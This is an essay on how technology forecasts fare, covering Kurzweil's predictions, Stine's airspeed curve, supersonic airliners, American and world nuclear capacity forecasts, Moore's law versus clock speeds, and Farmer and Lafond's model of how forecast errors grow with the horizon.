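Kurzweil did better when he stayed close to a measured trend in computing. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. (AI for Good, a United Nations platform, gives his deadline as 2000.) He expected portable computers to be people's main computers by 2009, and laptops first outsold desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008. His 1990 forecast that portable computers would connect people to international information networks also came true, but it was less original than his admirers suggest. According to IEEE Spectrum, the French were already using almost three million online terminals in 1987.

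Kurzweil's forecast for the price of computing was too optimistic. He expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, about 1,800 times fewer. The comparison is unfair to him because it uses an ordinary processor, and he assumed that calculations for neural networks would be at least a hundred times cheaper. Even with a hundredfold allowance, the Apple computer was about 18 times too slow, and it was also too expensive.

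The law was a poorer guide to products. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses projecting images onto the retina. Smaller, cheaper chips made such devices easier to build but did not solve the optical problems or make people want to wear them.

In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware materials and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone extending the methods of 1999 would have predicted this. Kurzweil had also forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this forecast wrong because it required both, but it was right about neural networks,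 the part that mattered for AI.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is human-level AI by 2029, which he has kept to since 1999. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his broad version, that AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a narrower one, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. Kurzweil argues that if a computer didn't pass until 2033, he would lose the bet but his view of the future would still be essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen.

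Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks much closer to right than the centuries that some critics expected. In 2010 neuroscientists and AI researchers were still objecting that his timeline was highly unrealistic and that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. In late 2026 AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They don't yet do everything people can, so the broad version of his forecast could still fail. The critics' objections come from accounts of the dispute and not from a survey, so they don't show what the typical researcher expected in 1999.

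The law accounts for only part of this success. It predicted cheap computing, and Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that enough computing was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. He thought the most promising way to develop the software was to copy the brain's design, eventually by sending robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries to scan it. Today's leading systems came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil expected something similar in the essay, with computers learning to read in the 2010s and then working through all the world's literature, but he gave this far less space than brain scanning.

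A reader of Armstrong's 2019 results suggested two ways to correct Kurzweil's forecasts for optimism, since he might be about ten years early or change might take twice as long as he expects. The first correction would move his 1999 forecast about AI to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059. Either would have improved his forecasts about virtual reality and life expectancy, but judging by the progress so far, both would probably make his AI forecast worse.

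## Aircraft speed and nuclear power, two trends that stopped

Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving because engineers would replace each method as it neared its limit. In 1961, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine had applied the same reasoning to transport in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* and concluded that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. Aircraft speeds almost stopped rising a few years after he wrote. American officials expected nuclear power to grow for the rest of the century, but it stalled in the 1970s.

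### Stine's curve

Stine plotted the highest speed people had reached against the date. A person could run at about 10 miles per hour (mph) in 30,000 BC and ride a horse at 30 mph by about 2000 BC. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and aircraft from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a faster kind always took over.

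An exponential trend is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic speed axis. Stine's curve still bent upward on such a chart, and when he extended it, it became vertical in 1982. The curve showed hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's population formula from the year before. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, but he inferred from the curve that a breakthrough must be coming.

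Stine had some grounds for confidence. By his account, members of the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research drew a similar curve in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. Stine described this prediction only after it had come true, but other forecasts of the time were more often too cautious than too optimistic. Soon after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected the first crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. *Look* magazine, which pooled expert opinion, at first put the Moon landing in the 1990s, but two years later, by January 1960, it had correctly predicted both dates.

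Colonel William Davis, a former head of the Air Force office, published a plot of about a hundred years of speed records in the quarterly review of Air University (1960). Each type of vehicle got faster by a roughly constant percentage a year, and across all types that percentage was rising. Davis concluded that the rate of progress seemed independent of money and effort. He thought extra effort put a discovery into production sooner but did not make the discovery itself happen sooner. If he had been right, budget cuts could not have ended the trend.

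Stine believed that every important trend behaved this way. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He ended by telling readers to look back at the past twenty-five years and expect "just as much change in the next ten years".

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objects that the curve joins four or five unrelated histories. Horses, trains and aircraft each got faster for their own reasons, and none of those reasons implied that anyone would find a successor to the rocket. Stine's forecast also conflicted with the speed of light, which physicists had understood as a limit since 1905. Even accelerating a 100-ton ship to 99.99 percent of that speed would take as much energy as about 150 million one-megaton bombs release.

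Kurzweil's computing series also combines separate technologies, and it kept rising through five of them. So it can be reasonable to extend a trend across successive technologies, but only if there is another technology to take over. Stine had noticed that aircraft speeds were starting to flatten, and he was right that rockets would take over. Apollo astronauts travelled at almost 25,000 mph in 1969, but nobody has gone much faster since.

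### Speeds before and after 1965

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, made about nineteen years' worth of progress in one flight. From then until 1965, counting that jump, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

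In 1965 Lockheed's YF-12A reached 2,070 mph, a little over three times the speed of sound, or Mach 3. Its close relative the SR-71 reached 2,193 mph in 1976, a gain of 11 mph a year. That record has stood for fifty years. The X-15 rocket plane flew at 4,520 mph in the 1960s, but a bomber had to carry it into the air.

Progress was therefore fastest in the nine years just before it stopped, so a forecaster who checked the records in 1965 for signs of a slowdown would have found that progress was speeding up.

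Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier, with the Boeing 707 of 1958, which cruised at about 600 mph.

### Why faster flight did not pay

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves, which carry energy away much as a ship's bow wave does. Overcoming the extra drag takes more fuel, and supersonic travel burns roughly five to seven times as much as ordinary flight. Long thin shapes and narrow wings suit supersonic speeds but give poor lift at take-off and landing, so designers have to compromise.

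Heat is the other difficulty. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* explains that the SR-71's skin got hotter than 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminium. Lockheed built it from titanium instead, which wore out a drill bit after seventeen holes. Panels welded in summer fell apart because the city added more chlorine to the water used to wash them. Concorde's designers avoided much of this by staying near Mach 2, where aluminium could still withstand the heat.

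Drag and heat made supersonic flight expensive but not impossible. Passengers and cargo made up only about 6 percent of Concorde's weight, compared with 20 percent of a Boeing 747's. With 2 percent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

Noise limited where supersonic aircraft could fly. A supersonic aircraft produces a boom along its whole route, across a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft produce 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how people would react, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). More than 15,000 residents complained, and 27 percent of those polled did not think they could learn to live with the booms. The FAA effectively banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

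That left few routes and few buyers. In 1959 a British government committee had estimated that airlines might want between 150 and 500 supersonic aircraft, and at one point airlines held options on more than 100 Concordes. Then the oil crisis raised the price of fuel, and the 747 made ordinary seats cheaper. A Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate, and carried about a quarter as many passengers. Nearly every airline cancelled its options. Fourteen Concordes entered service, all with the state airlines of Britain and France.

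Military speeds levelled off for a different reason. The Air Force wanted 62 B-70 bombers that could cruise at Mach 3, but in 1959 the White House cut the plan to a prototype because missiles looked like a better use of the money. The next year, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 spy plane at the altitude where the B-70 was supposed to be safe. Congress later voted money for a fighter version of the SR-71, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, refused to spend it because he thought slower, cheaper aircraft could do the job. He also had Lockheed cut up the tools for building more of the planes and sell them for scrap.

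### The plans that assumed the trend

President Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic airliner in 1963. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project, attributes the decision to fear that Concorde would capture the market and to a general belief in the industry and government agencies that such an aircraft was the next inevitable advance. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme.

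Kennedy named three dangers that might justify stopping: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and sonic booms that the public would not accept. Each made the others worse. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery was too heavy. The FAA then chose a much larger aircraft because it might at least make money. The weight grew from the 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal to 750,000. A heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom, and the expected pressure on the ground at cruising speed rose to 2 pounds per square foot, above the earlier limit of 1.5. This made flights over land even less acceptable, but the larger aircraft needed those routes to cover its costs.

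Two reviews for President Nixon in 1969 were unfavourable, and one included advice to end the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. In March 1971, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding.

Britain and France had signed a treaty with no exit clause, so they finished Concorde even though spending rose to about five times the first estimate. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. In the 1970s, forecasters still expected a successor. BJT's *Yesterday's view of today* (2018) describes a NASA report from that decade with a target date of 1995 for a second generation of supersonic airliners, much larger than Concorde and able to cruise at up to 2,000 mph. The report was right that manufacturers would pursue fuel efficiency and share the cost of new aircraft through international partnerships.

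Plans for crewed spaceflight extended the trend further. In August 1969, a few weeks after Apollo 11, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun presented a schedule that would have put people on Mars in 1982. A group advising Nixon then offered several programmes, the faster ones with a first Mars expedition in the 1980s. Nixon approved only the space shuttle, and nobody has yet gone to Mars. The warning sign was NASA's budget, which had peaked in 1966, three years before the Moon landing. Davis had thought that progress did not depend on funding, but in spaceflight the achievements followed the funding by a few years, so they looked most impressive when funding was already falling.

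### Supersonic travel in 2026

No airline flies supersonic passengers today, although the US ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit, and it aims to finalize the rule by mid-2027. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA is testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump".

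The American company Boom wants to sell an airliner called Overture. Boom's small test jet has flown faster than sound several times (National Geographic, *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde*, 2026). In November, the company ran the core of Overture's engine for the first time (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). It also plans to use the core in gas turbines that power AI data centres. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) links this business to growing doubts about the airliner. In October, Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

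Boom designed Overture to fly at Mach 1.7. If it succeeds, it will be slower than the airliner that entered service in 1976.

### Forecasts of nuclear capacity

Forecasters of nuclear power never had a long record to extrapolate from. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Goodman and Krymm count two power reactors in the world in 1955, 66 in 1965 and about 200 in 1975. Capacity grew from 7 to 92 gigawatts (GW) between 1965 and 1975, or about 29 percent a year. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.

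The table compares forecasts for the United States with what happened.

| Forecast made in | Target year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 GW | 52 GW |
| 1967 | 1980 | 145 GW | 52 GW |
| 1971 | 1980 | 151 GW | 52 GW |
| 1974 | 1980 | 102 GW | 52 GW |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 GW | 98 GW |
| December 1974 | 2000 | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW |
| 1975 | 2000 | at least 625 GW | 98 GW |
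| Late 1970s | 1995 | 186–224 GW | 99 GW |

The forecasts for 1980 and the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of December 1974 come from Goodman and Krymm. Gielecki and Hewlett quote the commission's 1972 forecast in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The figure from 1975 is a revised minimum that the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) took from the commission's successor. Roberts, a project manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, obtained the last forecast from the Department of Energy.

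Among forecasts of nuclear power in 1980, the one from 1962 was the most accurate, even though it had the longest horizon. Later forecasters had more data, but it came from a boom. Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, reported that utilities planned 30 new nuclear plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, and that the Atomic Energy Commission kept raising its long-range projection. The 1971 forecast for 1980 was almost three times too high.

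Forecasters then lowered their near-term forecasts but not their long-term ones. Between 1972 and 1974, the forecast for 1980 fell from 132 to 102 GW, while the bottom of the commission's range for 2000 rose from 825 to 850 GW. *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974), a NASA report, still cites an estimate that nuclear energy would match or exceed fossil fuels by 2000. In 2000, nuclear energy supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

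The world forecasts show that a prediction may be far too high even if it assumes a trend will slow. If nuclear capacity had kept growing at its 1965–75 rate, it would have reached about 56,000 GW by 2000, roughly six times the capacity that Goodman and Krymm expected from power stations of every kind. They instead forecast 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity, which required growth of about 16 percent a year. The world had about 350 GW in 2000, so their forecast was still about ten times too high.

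### Why the orders stopped

Nuclear plants cost far more to build than estimated. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, which compares early estimates with actual costs, calls the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story". In 1979 dollars, estimates from 1963–68 put the cost of a plant at about $290 per kilowatt of capacity. Estimates from 1973–74 put it at $680, and plants that utilities completed in the 1980s cost about $2,225.

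Utilities also needed less power than they had expected. Goodman and Krymm write that extrapolation had firmly convinced forecasters that electricity use would keep growing by 7 to 8 percent a year for the rest of the century. At 7.5 percent, demand would have grown sixfold between 1975 and 2000, but in the United States it roughly doubled.

Regulators added new rules for nuclear plants throughout the 1970s. A 1971 court decision forced them to weigh the environmental harms and benefits of almost every plant against the alternatives. In March 1979, confused operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down the emergency cooling system, and perhaps a third of the reactor core melted, according to The Wilson Quarterly (1985). Regulators responded with stricter requirements, so existing reactors had to shut down for changes and unfinished ones became more expensive.

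The decline of nuclear power began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, and none of the reactors they ordered after 1973 entered service. Cost estimates had already more than doubled by 1973–74.

Regulation's share of the earlier rise in cost is harder to determine. A new safety rule raises the cost of materials and labour, and a delay adds interest, so the same dollar can count as a regulatory cost or a construction cost. Gielecki and Hewlett don't assign shares, but they list slower demand, rising operating costs, unresolved waste disposal, complex regulation and state commissions that no longer let utilities recover whatever they spent on a plant.

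France helps to separate these causes because it had the same problem with demand. A 1973 forecast put its electricity use in 2000 at 750 terawatt-hours, but actual use was 430, according to figures reproduced by Global Chance, a French energy research group. The state utility EDF still cancelled none of its orders, and France ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed. Weak demand stopped construction only where someone had both the power to cancel orders and a financial reason to do so.

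South Korea is the usual counterexample to the idea that reactors must become more expensive. Its reported construction costs per kilowatt fell between the 1970s and the 2000s as it repeatedly built a few standard designs. People who blame regulation and one-off designs for rising American costs rely heavily on this record. Sceptics reply that the figures come from the Korean power industry and are hard for outsiders to check. Even if the figures are too low, I think they count against any explanation based on reactor physics, which is the same in both countries.

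The United States still has only about 100 GW of nuclear capacity in 2026. It has completed just two reactors ordered since the 1970s, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate.

### Three kinds of stop

A trend can stop because of a physical limit, a cost that nobody will pay or a political decision. People could see the physical limits first, but that did little to help them predict when a trend would stop. The speed of light ruled out Stine's forecast from the start, yet it would have allowed the aircraft record to rise another 300,000-fold. Drag and heating are much closer limits, and engineers understood them well in the 1950s, but they didn't prevent the X-15 from flying at twice the SR-71's speed. Physics affected airliners mainly by making seats more expensive.

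That price was foreseeable, and the Stanford institute warned about it before the American project began. Every step beyond the speed of sound made a journey more expensive for the customer, while every new generation of computers made a calculation cheaper. A forecaster in the 1960s could have used this difference to judge which of Albright's two long trends, in aircraft and in computing, was more likely to last.

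Costs were harder to see in nuclear power. General Electric and Westinghouse sold several early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large losses, so the recent sale prices a utility would have seen in 1965 were well below what the plants cost to build. Clear warnings came in the early 1970s, when cost estimates kept rising and forecasters cut their nuclear projections for 1980 even as oil became much more expensive.

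Political decisions were the hardest to predict. Six changed votes in the House would have saved the American supersonic airliner in March 1971. But by then Boeing had told the government that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, so a different vote would probably have produced two prototypes and little else. Concorde kept its political support, and airlines still did not want it. Politics made much more difference to nuclear power. France's government kept building reactors, which came to supply most of the country's electricity.

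The new American noise rule will help show how much the ban on supersonic flight over land mattered. If airlines buy large numbers of supersonic aircraft once they can fly them over land, the ban mattered more than Concorde's finances suggest.

### Looking back thirty years from 1965

Suppose a forecaster in 1965 had taken the previous thirty years as a guide to the next thirty. The table extends two series by the linear and exponential rules.

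| Speed in mph | 1935 | 1965 | 1995, same amount added | 1995, same factor | 1995, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft record | 441 | 2,070 | 3,700 | 9,700 | 2,193 |
| Typical new airliner | about 200 | about 600 | 1,000 | 1,800 | about 600 |

Both rules give figures that are far too high, and using only the latest data would not have helped. At the 1956–65 rate of 129 mph a year, the record would have reached about 5,900 mph by 1995. The older rate of 16 mph a year gives about 2,550 mph, the closest of the four figures. But a forecaster who had relied on that rate in 1956 would have failed to predict the record's fastest decade of growth.

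The exercise doesn't work for nuclear power, because there were no power reactors for most of those thirty years. A ten-year window gives a useless forecast. World capacity grew almost a thousandfold from 1955 to 1965, and another thousandfold increase by 1975 would have meant about 7,000 GW instead of the 92 GW that Goodman and Krymm counted.

The airliner figures are the most instructive because they match what governments were funding. The forecast range of 1,000 to 1,800 mph includes Concorde's speed of about 1,350 mph and reaches the speeds Boeing was aiming for. The planners had extended the trend competently. To learn that it was about to end, they would have had to look beyond speed data to the Stanford market study, which the government already had.

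## Computer chips and cost curves, and how forecast errors grow

For decades, each new generation of computer chips had more transistors and also ran faster. Around 2005, processors almost stopped getting faster, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. A forecast made in 2000 could turn out very accurate or very wrong, depending on which trend the forecaster had extended.

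### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The number was doubling every year, and he extended the line to 1975, when it reached 65,000. He expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", in a passage reproduced by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*.

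Moore used only five years of data to forecast ten years of growth, about a thousandfold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the forecast held up, which is true of the densest memory chips, but a typical microprocessor of 1975 had only about 5,000 transistors. That year Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

The slower rate lasted far longer than the decade Moore had in mind. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. The count doubled every 2.03 years on average, though keeping up that pace took more and more researchers. If it had doubled every year, a chip in 2021 would have had about 44 million times as many transistors as the M1 Max.

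Part of the growth came from making chips bigger. The M1 Max covers 420 square millimetres and the 1971 chip covered 12, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.6 years. Manufacturers now also join several pieces of silicon and count them as one chip. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors spread across two pieces of the largest size the printing equipment can make and two smaller ones.

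Brooks notes that people have used "Moore's law" for the doubling of several different things, including transistor numbers, switching speed and memory. This makes it hard to settle whether the law has ended. The LessWrong post *the pace of progress 4 years later* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that it has. Someone who counts transistors per package can disagree with him while accepting the same facts.

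### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating the chip, a relationship now known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

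where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor:

- C falls by a factor of 1.4.
- V² falls by a factor of 2.
- f can rise by a factor of 1.4, because smaller transistors switch faster.
- Power per transistor therefore halves.
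- The area of each transistor also halves, so each square millimetre of chip produces as much heat as before.

This worked only as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But as the threshold falls, the current that the transistor leaks when it is off grows exponentially. By the mid-2000s, the leakage was too large for engineers to keep lowering the voltage.

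When voltage is fixed, the fall in capacitance and the rise in clock frequency cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Desktop processors reached 3.8 GHz in 2004 and then stayed close to that speed for years.

A second source of speed was running out. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, explained that clock speed had doubled with each generation because transistors became 1.4 times faster and designers cut the number of logic stages between clock ticks by a factor of 1.4. Kahng chaired the design group of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the industry used to coordinate its suppliers. He put the practical minimum at about 14 to 16 gate delays per tick (a gate delay is the time a simple circuit takes to switch). Designers were approaching that minimum,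 so the doubling would have slowed even if voltages had kept falling.

### What the industry had forecast

More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap. The table compares clock speeds from three editions with those of fast desktop processors.

| Roadmap edition | 2005 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.15 GHz | | |
| 2001 | 5.2 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz |
| 2003 | 5.2 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 39.7 GHz |
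| Actual | 3.8 GHz | under 4 GHz | about 4 GHz |

The 1999 figure comes from the industry news site Design & Reuse, the 2001 figures from Kahng, and the 2003 figures from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003). As with nuclear power, forecasters raised their long-range figures just before the trend stopped. The forecast for 2016 was about ten times too high.

The roadmap's numbers were partly targets. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in writing it, and engineers used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. But Intel gave the public much the same forecasts. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, from the time of the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, lists the company's plans for processors with 400 million transistors running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. According to a reader's comment on AnandTech's *Hitting switches*, Intel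 had given 2005 as the date for such desktop machines. Intel's desktop chips passed 400 million transistors about two years late, and none has run at 10 GHz.

The 2003 roadmap did much better on transistor counts. It forecast 2.2 billion for a high-performance processor in 2010 and 8.8 billion in 2016. Intel sold server processors with 2.3 billion in 2010 and 7.2 billion in 2016. The forecasts were accurate partly because two errors offset each other. The chips had only about half the forecast number of transistors per square millimetre, but they were much larger than the roadmap had assumed.

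Engineers had the information to doubt the clock-speed forecast. Kahng's slides contain both the 28.8 GHz figure and the warning that the "speed knob" was running out. They also show leakage rising a thousandfold as the threshold voltage falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, which is so low that a transistor hardly turns off.

The power formula shows a similar conflict in the 2003 edition. It projected that between 2003 and 2016 the number of transistors would rise 20-fold and clock speed 13-fold, while voltage would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 volts and the smallest features would shrink to 22 percent of their size. If capacitance shrank in line with feature size and the same share of transistors kept switching, power would have risen about 26-fold, to nearly 4,000 watts, but the roadmap allowed only 288. Designers can leave parts of a chip idle, but to stay within that limit they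 would have had to give up most of the speed or most of the working transistors.

The 2007 edition finally lowered the forecast. It started from 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8 percent a year, which was still too high.

### Many processors instead of a faster one

Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Kahng had described the advantage in 2002. A core with a slower clock can run on a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed. If the slower clock lets designers cut the voltage by 20 percent, the pair uses 64 percent as much power as the single core.

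Adding cores was also a better use of space. Kahng cites a rule of thumb that a new processor design took two to three times the area of the old one and was only 50 percent faster. Two copies of the old design took up about the same area as the new one and could do up to 100 percent more work than a single copy.

That gain depends on dividing the work among cores. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, adding cores can never make it more than ten times faster. Graphics chips, which have thousands of small arithmetic units, suit work that divides easily, such as neural networks, where most of the multiplications can run at the same time. AI developers therefore lost much less than other programmers did when clock speeds stopped rising.

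The table shows how two forecasts from the same pair of Intel processors would have turned out. Each assumes that growth continued at its 1978–2004 average yearly rate.

| Measure | 1978 (8086) | 2004 (Pentium 4) | Forecast for 2023 | Actual in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 5 MHz | 3.8 GHz | about 480 GHz | about 6 GHz at peak |
| Transistors | 29,000 | 112 million | about 47 billion | 25 to 92 billion (Apple's M3 series) |

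The clock-speed forecast is about 80 times too high, and the transistor forecast falls within the range of a single product family. The two forecasters would have used the same rule, window and horizon.

Other measures fell between these extremes. The number of calculations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. Kurzweil's curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000. The Apple computer that a blogger used to test Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 performed about 1.1 trillion per $1,000. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different kinds of calculation, but it implies a doubling about every 2.2 years. Computation per dollar therefore clearly kept growing long after clock speeds had stalled.

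These measures also differ in how closely they match what buyers want. Few people need a fast clock for its own sake, so engineers could give up clock speed and provide more computation in another way. A forecaster who had extended the trend in total computation would not have needed to know how engineers would continue it.

### Two rules tested on dozens of technologies

Computer chips may be a special case, so researchers have tested extrapolation on many technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six forecasting rules using cost and production data for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They tested the rules by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from only the data available in some past year and checking the result against what happened next.

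The best rule was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is the total number of units manufacturers have made, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of Q lowers the cost by the same percentage. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a constant percentage every year, and its forecasts were almost as accurate.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. If Q grows in proportion to e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall in proportion to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of bg. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The two laws' errors were usually in the same direction and about the same size.

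Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if production departs from its past trend. If factories stop producing, for example, costs stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling with time under Moore's law. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to predict production, which adds another source of error.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

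y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost and μ is the drift, which is negative when costs fall. The shock n(t) averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. With K = 0.15, a typical shock moves the cost about 15 percent away from the trend in one year. The shocks accumulate, so a shock that raises cost in one year also raises the starting point for every later year.

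Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of m consecutive yearly changes and extends it h years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways.

1. **Future shocks.** Each of the h years brings a new shock with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute hK².
2. **A wrong estimate of the drift.** The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster uses this average h times, which multiplies its error by h and the variance of that error by h². This contributes h²K²/m.

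Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

When the forecast horizon is as long as the period of past data, future random shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error. With five years of data and a thirty-year horizon, uncertainty about the drift accounts for 86 percent of that variance.

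For K = 0.15, thirty years of data and a thirty-year horizon, the variance is 0.0225 × (30 + 30) = 1.35. The standard deviation is the square root, 1.16 in log units, so the cost could easily turn out e^1.16, or about 3.2, times higher or lower than forecast. With only five years of data, the variance is 0.0225 × (30 + 180) = 4.73 and the factor is about 8.8.

When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. They could match the observed errors by assuming that 63 percent of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. For the cases below, this assumption multiplies the variance by about 1.7 to 1.9.

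| Window | Horizon | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 10 years | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |
| 5 years | 10 years | factor of 2.3 | factor of 2.9 |
| 30 years | 30 years | factor of 3.2 | factor of 4.9 |
| 10 years | 30 years | factor of 5.2 | factor of 9.1 |
| 5 years | 30 years | factor of 8.8 | factor of 17 |

A "typical error" here is one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more. The table assumes the forecaster knows K, but she can't estimate it well from five yearly changes.

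Whether a factor of 4.9 is large depends on how fast the technology improves. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 percent a year, which adds up to a 20-fold drop in thirty years. A forecaster with thirty years of data would put the chance that panels are no cheaper at the end at about 3 percent, and one with five years of data would put it at about 15 percent. Both can be much more confident that the cost will fall than about how far.

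### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only five yearly changes to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate Farmer and Lafond had derived. The match in the size of the errors is less impressive because they chose the 63 percent carry-over to produce it, although a single value could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons. Estimating the carry-over directly for each technology and averaging the results gives only about 25 percent.

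Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to sixteen years, the longest window tested in detail. This should happen if each technology keeps roughly the same drift. Drift varied enormously between technologies. The price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years, whereas the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks. Transistor prices fell by 39 percent a year with a K of 0.24, and the cost of reading DNA fell by 57 percent a year with a K of 0.83. The errors in the table would therefore be too small for a fast-moving technology.

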